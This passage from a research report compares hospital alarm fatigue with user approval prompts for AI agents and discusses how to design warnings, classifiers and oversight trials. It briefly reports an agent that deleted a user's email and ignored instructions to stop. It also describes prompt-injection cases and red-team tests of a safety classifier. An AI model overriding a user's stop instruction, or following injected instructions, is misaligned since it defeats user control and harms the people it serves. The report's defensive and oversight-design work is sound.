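|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

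The modeled response times rise steadily, as we would expect if useless alarms wear nurses down. But on the ward, nurses answered the typical alarm slightly faster after 80 or more useless ones than after fewer than 30. The modeled increase on the ward came from alarms that went unanswered for a very long time. Only 58 ward alarms followed 80 or more useless ones, so a few long absences could have had a large effect.

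The study was also too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients. A nurse with several demanding patients may hear more alarms and have less time to answer each one. Another nurse may know that a child's sensor keeps slipping and reasonably decide to finish another job first. Either situation could produce the same pattern without any loss of attention.

Bonafide's team then ran a larger study, with 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video, and adjusted for several of these factors. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable, or one in 235. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, but it varied widely with the situation.

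| Faster response | Slower response |
|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 minutes | Other alarms: 10.4 minutes |
| Nurse had one patient: 3.5 minutes | Nurse had more than two patients: 10.6 minutes |
| Nurse had under a year's experience: 4.4 minutes | Nurse had a year or more: 8.8 minutes |
| Child was on the complex care service: 5.3 minutes | Child was not: 11.1 minutes |
| Earlier alarms had needed intervention: 5.5 minutes | Earlier alarms had not: 10.7 minutes |
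| No family in the room: 6.3 minutes | Family in the room: 11.7 minutes |

This time, the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours didn't affect response times. Bonafide and colleagues suggest that nurses use rules of thumb to judge whether an alarm is likely to be life-threatening. The differences in the table mostly fit this explanation. A child with family in the room, for example, has someone who can call for help.

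CHOP Research Institute's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, a summary by the hospital that ran the study, reports that nurses responded to actionable alarms in under one minute on average. It attributes this to their skill at predicting which alarms would be important. But the study had only 50 actionable alarms, and nurses may already have been watching the sickest children more closely.

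Nurses with at least a year's experience took twice as long to respond as less experienced nurses, perhaps because they had learned which alarms could wait. But years of useless alarms could also have made them less responsive, an effect that a two-hour alarm count wouldn't detect. Response times also lengthened slightly with each hour of a shift, which could reflect tiredness, growing workload or the alarms themselves.

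*Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), a smaller observational study in a large children's hospital, supports the idea that nurses use context. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses failed to respond to nearly 70% of alarms in pediatric unit* reports that the nine nurses chose not to respond to 67% of alarms. The most common reason was that the situation was reassuring, for example because a medical team was already in the room. Sending another person may achieve nothing in that case, though the headline makes not responding sound like negligence.

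Alarm load had little effect on response times in emergency departments either. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. Responses to high-severity alarms slowed by one second for every extra 128 alarms an hour, and responses to low-severity alarms slowed by one second for every extra 4.8. Confirming an alarm doesn't necessarily mean examining the patient, so these times may not show how quickly patients were seen.

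The illustrative agent detector was right about once in 112 alerts, and the alarms nurses faced in the 2017 study were important even less often. The nurses still responded quickly to actionable alarms, which suggests that people can pick out a rare important alert when they have other evidence of danger. Anthropic's testers had much less evidence to judge by when they approved dangerous commands.

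### Alerts in the middle of other work

Clinicians also get alerts from their patient-record software. These alerts are more like an agent's approval prompts, because they appear on screen while the user is trying to do something else.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 primary care clinicians over three and a half years. Their software showed them about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders, and clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the warnings.

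Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One was overload, in which people have too much information to tell useful alerts from useless ones. The other was desensitization, in which people get used to an alert over time.

The results fit the overload explanation better, but only in part. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who would otherwise accept 20% of reminders would accept 14%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. But clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits were no less likely to accept reminders, so a heavy workload alone didn't explain the difference.

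Repeated reminders may be a result of low acceptance as well as a cause. The software presumably shows an ignored vaccine reminder again at a later visit, so clinicians who ignore many reminders would see more repeats even if repetition had no effect on their behavior. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians' averages, so they couldn't tell cause from effect.

Ancker and colleagues found no sign of desensitization. Responses to six new reminders, shown to 46 clinicians, didn't follow the expected early peak and then decline. However, they also describe an earlier study of alerts inviting doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Laboratory evidence on habituation is more consistent, perhaps because real alerts vary so much in usefulness.

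Ancker and colleagues note that clinicians often have good reasons to override alerts, though they sometimes miss a serious danger. Alerts can also appear at a bad time. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* quotes a clinician who quickly dismissed alerts when opening a patient's record: "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal." Someone who has just asked an agent to book a flight probably feels much the same about a security message.

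### Fatigue is hard to measure

Researchers don't agree on what alarm fatigue is, which makes it difficult to show what causes it. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) found no common definition. Some studies count alarms, some measure how quickly staff respond, and others survey staff about how they feel. A hospital could improve on one of these measures without improving on the others.

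In a Brazilian survey, *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, 28 of 33 nurses and 41 of 59 nursing technicians said frequent false alarms reduced attention or response. These are self-reports, and people are often poor judges of their own attention.

*Evaluating the Construct Validity of the Charité Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire* reports no clear association between the number of alarms and how fatigued staff feel. It describes a project by Sowan and colleagues that significantly reduced alarms in an intensive care unit without improving staff's alarm fatigue. The paper suggests that timing may matter, since random bursts of alarms might be more tiring than evenly spaced ones.

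Klopfenstein and colleagues also consider it unknown whether fewer nonactionable alarms would reduce fatigue or improve responses. The Charité questionnaire could help answer this, but when they wrote, nobody had used it to test an intervention. The common belief that more alarms cause more fatigue is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### What happens when hospitals cut alarms?

Small changes to a monitor's settings could remove many alarms. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (Jämsä, Uutela and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 6,571 alarms from operations on 562 patients. It estimated how many of the common alarms would disappear if the hospital lowered the alarm limits slightly, added a 10-second delay, or did both.

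| Alarm | Lower limit | Reduction from lower limit | Reduction from delay | Reduction from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood oxygen | 90% to 88% | 30% | 42% | 55% |
| Low blood pressure | 80 to 75 mmHg | 68% | 11% | 72% |
| Slow heart rate | 40 to 35 beats per minute | 82% | 55% | 97% |

The 82% figure comes from the paper's results section. The discussion section gives 8%, which must be a misprint, because a change that small combined with the delay couldn't produce a 97% reduction.

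These are the largest possible reductions, calculated from old data, and the hospital didn't test them on patients. Some measurements that had only just crossed the old limit might have gone on to cross the new one. Jämsä and colleagues also point out that it's debatable whether the lower limits are safe.

Delaying alarms briefly is promising because many end on their own. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. But a delay that is safe for one alarm can be deadly for another. Drew and colleagues calculated that waiting 10 seconds would have removed 85% of the true ventricular tachycardia alarms. They rejected a 30-second wait because every episode that lasted that long was a cardiac arrest.

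Switching off a single useless alarm may make little difference. Drew and colleagues' hospital silenced its alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which doesn't need treatment, and expected this to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, only about 1% of the total.

In a simulator, nursing staff seemed to respond better to alarms when the settings fit the patient. Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018), in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, had 30 nurses and nursing assistants care for mannequins while doing other tasks. Half faced 18 alarms under the default settings, and half faced 11 because the researchers had removed seven that needed no action. The group with fewer alarms addressed 86.7% of them, compared with 68.9% in the default group, and the share handled incorrectly was 2.6%, compared with 9.5%.

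The higher response rate doesn't show that people responded better to important alarms, because removing unnecessary alarms can raise the rate without changing anyone's behavior. Eight alarms in each version needed action. If people addressed all eight and half of the unnecessary ones, they would address 13 of 18 alarms (72%) under the default settings and 9.5 of 11 (86%) under the modified ones, which is close to the real results. The drop in errors is more encouraging, but the alarms that the researchers removed may have been the ones people got wrong more often.

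Results in real intensive care units were less positive. Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, studied two units in Israel that trained nurses to set alarm limits, previously the doctors' job. Observers counted any visible reaction to an alarm, even a glance at the monitor, as a response.

In the children's unit, the response rate rose from 65% to 69%, which could easily be chance. According to the paper's summary, the rate in the adult unit stayed at 50%, but the detailed results show a statistically significant fall from 64% to 45%. Observers also heard fewer alarms there, about 11 per half-hour session compared with 23 before the change. Staff in that unit seem to have responded to a smaller share of alarms even though alarms had become rarer. The two sets of observations were about a year and a half apart, so other changes could explain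 this.

Yet 67% of those surveyed in the adult unit said they had become more attentive to alarms. As in Li and colleagues' experiment, self-reports were a poor measure of performance.

Training may help somewhat. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that effective responses rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after nurses began using a manual. A response counted as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted it, and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. This was a before-and-after comparison, so the manual may not account for the whole increase.

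Staff can't fit alarms to patients if the controls are too hard to use. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (Sowan, Staggers and colleagues, 2021) had 30 intensive care nurses attempt 40 common tasks on a monitor used in their units. Half failed to change a lower blood pressure limit, and half failed to troubleshoot false heart-rhythm alarms. In Jämsä and colleagues' operating rooms, only 1.9% of alarms about a patient's condition came from a limit that someone had changed from the preset value.

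Another option is to change where alarms go. In Bonafide and colleagues' 2015 study, most alarms also sent the nurse a text message, but it gave only the room number and the word "monitor". *Reducing medical device alarms by an order of magnitude* (Koomen, Webster and colleagues, 2021) proposes connecting all of a patient's devices to a system that would combine related alarms, rank them and send them to the right person. The proposal is modelled on aviation. When one engine fails on a modern multi-engine airliner, the crew gets a caution on a screen instead of the highest level of alarm.

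Koomen and colleagues aim to reduce alarms by at least a factor of ten, but their paper describes a design rather than the results of a trial. They also warn that just widening the alarm limits would probably make monitoring less safe, because staff would learn later that a patient was getting worse.

None of these results shows that patients did better. The evidence on interventions is also limited. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review of nursing interventions in intensive care, found only nine eligible studies from 2021 to 2025, some of which were local improvement projects or surveys.

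### How far does the comparison with agents go?

Nurses and agent users both have to find a few important alerts among many that need no action. Both tend to keep default settings, even when these cause many unnecessary interruptions. Ignoring an alert isn't always careless in either group, because the person may have good reason to think it doesn't matter.

But nurses are trained, and responding to alarms is part of their job, whereas an agent's user may have no security training and has often delegated the task in order to do something else. The clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study are more like agent users because the alerts interrupted their other work, but they too were professionals who understood what the alerts were about.

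Nurses can also check an alarm without relying on the monitor, by looking through a window to see whether a child is playing or struggling to breathe. An agent's user often has only the agent's own account, so rereading the summary in the hidden deadline example would not provide an independent check.

Nurses usually find out whether an alarm mattered, so they can learn which ones to take seriously. An agent user who approves a harmful command may never discover the mistake, and so might learn from experience only that approving commands seems safe.

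Ignoring an alert also has different consequences. A patient may get worse if a nurse ignores an alarm, whereas an agent simply waits if a user ignores an approval prompt. The danger with a prompt is that the user approves the action without thinking, so a fast response can be worse than a slow one. We therefore can't use hospital response times to judge how safely people would handle approval prompts, though they are more relevant to alerts about an agent that is already causing harm.

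## How should warnings on agents be designed and tested?

Agents should rarely show warnings, because they should handle most decisions without asking the user. The evidence favors an agent that refuses clearly dangerous actions, carries out clearly safe ones, and interrupts only when an action is serious and the user probably knows something the agent doesn't. Each of these choices has drawbacks, and experiments have tested them only separately, if at all. A trial with about 190 people per group could show whether a warning makes people stop more dangerous actions.

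### Block, allow or ask?

When software detects a dangerous action and leaves the decision to the user, the user may approve it anyway. In one part of Yan's experiment, 44 people supervised the simulated day with help from a model. The model allowed eight of the 18 actions and left the other ten for the participant to decide, including all seven that the user hadn't requested. Participants approved 46% of the unrequested actions (142 of 308). Blocking all ten would have stopped every unrequested action, but also three actions that the task required.

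Hossain and colleagues tested blocking directly. Their monitoring software records what an agent does and compares each new action with the user's instructions. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked actions without asking anyone, one agent's rate of unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, though blocking interfered slightly with legitimate tasks.

The main drawback of blocking is that the software will sometimes stop safe actions. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured for its classifier, an agent that takes 100 actions a day would have about two safe actions blocked per working week. Google doesn't block malware sites outright, partly because determined users might turn the protection off. But someone who clicks a link wants that particular page, whereas an agent can often do the same job another way. Anthropic says Claude usually needs only one retry after a wrongful block.

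Whether to ask depends heavily on how well the user judges. Suppose an action has a chance *p* of being dangerous. Letting a dangerous action run costs *L*, blocking a safe one costs *B*, and interrupting the user costs *C*. The user refuses dangerous actions with probability *a* and safe ones with probability *f*. The average costs are:

allow: *pL*

block: (1 − *p*)*B*

ask: *C* + *p*(1 − *a*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fB*

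Suppose a dangerous action takes ten hours to repair, a wrongful block wastes five minutes, a prompt takes one minute, and users refuse 5% of safe requests.

| Share of dangerous actions the user refuses | Asking is cheapest when the chance of danger is |
|---|---|
| 13.6% | Never |
| 50% | Between 0.4% and 1.2% |
| 90% | Between 0.2% and 5.8% |

If users catch dangerous actions at the rate Anthropic's testers did, asking them for approval is never the best choice. It is better to allow actions with less than about a 0.8% chance of danger and block the rest. Asking makes more sense when a wrongful block wastes a lot of time. If it wasted an hour because the agent had no other way to do the task, asking a user who catches half of dangerous actions would be best when the chance of danger is between about 1% and 16%.

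### Keep interruptions rare

Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. Google limited Chrome's newest warning so that the median user saw it less than once a week. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and concludes that asking a tired reviewer to check too many actions can reduce safety.

Fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. Yan's model cut the number from 18 to 10, but participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% when they had to approve every action. Eighteen prompts in a session of about 11 minutes probably aren't enough to wear people down, so this is weak evidence against making prompts rare. It suggests that removing prompts for safe actions achieves little if the remaining ones are no easier to judge.

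When warnings are rare, the agent does more without anyone watching. Designers can limit the damage by matching the interruption to the stakes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of intervention in OpenAI's Operator. The agent asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks entirely. Active supervision demands the most from users, who have to keep watching a task they wanted to hand over.

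### Show the consequence and a way to check it

Many approval prompts show a command without explaining its effect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that agent products give the most information about file edits and whole plans. For individual commands, which account for most prompts, users typically see just the raw command on one line.

Hossain and colleagues' best-performing prompt quoted the user's original restriction word for word, named the exact file and recipient, stated the combined effect of the action and earlier steps, and linked that statement to the supporting records. People who saw it answered 81.7% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 57.1% for a conventional prompt. Their median decision time was 33 seconds, compared with 39 seconds for people who saw the same facts as a chronological log.

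For the hidden deadline email, a useful alert might read, "The assistant marked one message as read and left it out of this summary." Its main button would open that message, so the user could check it in a few seconds without understanding prompt injection. A warning that only urges caution leaves people to find the right check themselves, and many of the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment failed to do so.

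Better information takes effort to read. Hossain and colleagues' participants rated their workload at 43.0 out of 100 with the fuller prompt and 27.3 with the conventional one. The extra effort seems acceptable once a week but not 50 times a day. The fuller prompt also didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests, the same number as with the log.

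The statement also needs a reliable source. Hossain and colleagues based theirs on a separate record of the agent's actions instead of the agent's own description, and their monitor reports missing evidence as missing rather than treating it as safe. Users can't rely on a warning if outside content can alter what it shows.

### Make refusal easy and avoid a green light

Chrome's redesigned certificate warning raised the share of users who heeded the warning from 37% to 62%, probably more through its layout than its wording. An agent's alert can use the same approach, with a prominent button for the safe choice and a less prominent way to continue. Waiting is usually safe for an agent, so closing the alert should leave the action undone.

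Some current prompts make approval easier than refusal. When Claude Code asks for permission to run a shell command, three of the four choices approve the command. According to Anthropic's documentation, pressing Shift+Tab normally switches between permission modes, but it approves a plan if one is waiting for approval, so someone trying to change modes could approve a plan by accident.

Users who refuse an agent's action should also have options other than ending the task. If refusing destroys an hour's work, they have a strong reason to approve the action instead. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that a person needs to be able to change a plan, pause the agent, revoke its passwords and restore a safe state.

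Pushing people to refuse makes sense only when alerts are right fairly often. If 999 of every 1,000 prompts are for harmless actions, a layout that doubles refusals mostly blocks useful work.

Users can also read a standing green light as approval of everything the agent does. A plain list of actions, such as "sent two emails, marked three as read", would give them more information than a green tick without implying that someone had checked the actions. But users can take in a tick at a glance, and many won't read a list.

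### Ask about plans more than steps

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions, which suggests but doesn't prove that they give plans more thought. One plan can also replace dozens of prompts. The user sees it before the agent has done anything, when it's still easy to change.

But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later step. Attacks can also arrive after approval. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, a plan to send summary totals to the auditor would have looked fine, because the agent hadn't yet read the note with the hidden instructions. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that plans did less to help people intervene once something had gone wrong.

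Plan approval therefore needs to be paired with a check on the agent's later steps. In Claude Code, one way to approve a plan also starts auto mode, so the user decides on the direction and a classifier reviews later actions. A good compromise would be to ask the user again only when the agent is about to take an irreversible action that the plan didn't mention.

### Lockdown Mode: removing the dangerous features

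A more drastic approach is to take the decision away from the user, for example by switching off the features an attacker would need. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that limits how ChatGPT connects to the outside world, so that a successful prompt injection has fewer ways to send private data to an attacker. OpenAI introduced it for several organizational plans on February 13, 2026, and extended it to personal accounts and self-serve business accounts from June 4.

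OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists what changes:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, so results may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web |
| Deep research, which produces long reports from many sources | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Code made in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | Users can't give it network access |
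| File downloads for data analysis | Off, though users can still upload files |
| Connected apps | Restricted on personal and self-serve business accounts; administrators decide in managed workspaces |

This mode's protection doesn't depend on detecting an attack or on a user noticing a warning. OpenAI says it disables some features entirely because it can't otherwise provide strong guarantees of data safety. But users give up a lot, since one of the features the mode disables is ChatGPT's agent. OpenAI said at launch that most users didn't need the mode.

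Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, and instructions hidden in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still make an answer wrong. In a managed workspace that allows email access, an attack could presumably still make a summary omit an important message. ChatGPT displays a "LOCKDOWN MODE" label where the user types, and some people may think this means the answers themselves are safe.

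Users on personal and self-serve business accounts can also turn the mode off for a single chat from that same label. This makes the mode more practical, but a person who wants a blocked feature can turn off the protection just when it matters.

A narrower version restricts only the dangerous step. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker whose employer limits refunds because some customers will lie. ChatGPT's link check follows this idea and can stop private data from leaving even after an attacker has fooled the agent. OpenAI uses this approach because filters often miss well-developed attacks, which can look like ordinary business email.

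### Auto mode: letting a classifier decide

Anthropic's auto mode keeps the agent's features but replaces most of the user's approvals. Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set to allow, block or ask about particular actions. It then allows most read-only actions and edits in the project folder. Most other actions go to a classifier, including shell commands, network requests and changes outside the project.

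The classifier judges each action mainly from the user's messages and the agent's actions. In the version that Anthropic described in March, it didn't receive Claude's explanations, so Claude couldn't use them to get an action approved. It also doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages, which could contain hidden instructions. Separate software scans that content and warns Claude about anything suspicious.

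Anthropic's March design worked in two stages. A quick filter, tuned to favor blocking, wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower check of the flagged actions then reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4%. By default, the current classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data outside the project, deleting cloud storage in bulk and changing live systems. Claude receives the reason for a block and usually tries another approach.

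After auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code starts showing permission prompts again, and approving the prompted action resumes auto mode. Users have more reason to read these prompts because they are much rarer than ordinary permission prompts and follow repeated blocks. But Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so many of these prompts may be false alarms too.

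Anthropic released auto mode on March 24, 2026, as a research preview for teams, and made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14. In October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans. The current documentation lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal and code editor sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organizations that use Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law.

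Outside organizations have also tested the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, added artificial attacks to real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%, counting both those Apollo had shared and those it had kept secret.

Another test gives little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running auto mode. With permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720.

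### Why keep people involved?

Classifiers miss some dangerous actions, often because they misjudge what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to clean up a proposed code change without intending it to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier has to infer this intent, which the user already knows.

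Users can state limits in advance. If someone tells Claude not to publish any code, the classifier blocks attempts to publish it. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time instead of storing the limit as a rule, so the limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a permanent blocking rule for any limit that must be guaranteed. Yan cites a case where this mattered. A safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email and didn't stop when she told it to.

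In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes turning off auto mode on live systems so he can check each action himself. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he says. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Both accounts come from satisfied customers on Anthropic's own website, but they show where experienced users still want control.

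However, being responsible doesn't make people better at spotting danger. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if people approve actions as a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the company's policy says. A company could then blame an employee for missing a problem that few people would have caught. It makes more sense to involve people where they have an advantage, such as setting limits, judging plans and deciding what to say to a colleague.

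Some people also prefer to supervise closely. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 30.8% of software practitioners said they reviewed changes step by step. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What EU law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

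Under Article 14, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for unexpected behavior and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely with a button or something similar. They should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For some systems that identify people from a distance, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

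These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but the EU postponed them in July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses listed in the law's Annex III, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

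Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't* lists recruitment, credit scoring, education and border control among the Annex III areas. So an agent that screens job applicants would probably have to comply, while one that books flights probably wouldn't.

Article 14 doesn't require an approval prompt for every action or specify what share of problems overseers must catch. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a one-time disclaimer noticed something wrong in only about 9% of tasks. A company might try to meet the automation bias requirement with a notice telling staff not to trust the system too much, but a behavioral test would be much better evidence that they can oversee it effectively.

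### A trial that could settle the question

A good trial would randomly assign users to an agent with a safety status indicator or the same agent without one. That comparison is essential because neither HAT-Lab nor Anthropic's experiment made it. Participants should use the agent for their own work, where mistakes matter to them, and for long enough to get used to the warnings.

Suppose participants approve 50 actions per working day for four weeks, or 1,000 in total. At a random point, the researchers replace the text of one request with a clearly dangerous action. They block the dangerous action whatever the user chooses, then let the original request continue. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends this kind of test, with harmless but wrong proposals that the system stops before they take effect. Participants would agree beforehand to staged requests, without knowing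 when one will appear.

One danger in 1,000 requests is far closer to everyday use than the tests in which half the requests were bad, although nobody knows the true rate. The warnings should also be imperfect. If the detector flags the staged danger and wrongly flags 0.4% of the other requests, each person with the indicator would see about five warnings, one of them correct.

The main result would be the share of people in each group who refuse the staged danger. The number of people needed per group is approximately:

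*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the refusal rates without and with the indicator. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To detect a rise from 13.6%, the rate among Anthropic's testers, to 25%:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.1175 + 0.1875) / 0.114² ≈ 184

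A slightly more cautious version of the formula gives 187, so about 190 people per group is a reasonable target. If a quarter of participants drop out, as in Vance and colleagues' three-week phone experiment, researchers would need to recruit about 250 per group. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise to 20%, would take about 535 per group.

The trial also has to count how often users refuse safe actions, since an indicator could increase refusals just by making people nervous. Researchers could stage one safe request that looks alarming, such as deleting a folder of temporary files, and compare how often each group refuses it. Refusals of unstaged requests are harder to interpret, because users sometimes refuse a safe action they don't want.

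To measure false reassurance, researchers could stage a danger that the detector misses and compare how often each group catches it. This test should use different participants, because someone who has just caught one staged danger will look harder for the next. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 13.6% to 6.8% would take about 310 people per group, so a trial just large enough to detect the benefit could easily miss this harm.

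Records of everyday behavior could show sooner that users are becoming less careful. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between how carefully people think they checked, what they did to check, and whether they fixed the problem. To measure what people did to check, researchers could record how often, on days without a warning, participants open the agent's log, inspect changed files, run their own tests or question the agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* suggests also measuring mental workload and how well people recover after a mistake.

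The analysis should include participants who turn the prompts off and count them in their original group. Otherwise, an indicator could look successful among the people who remained, even if it led its most irritated users to skip every check.
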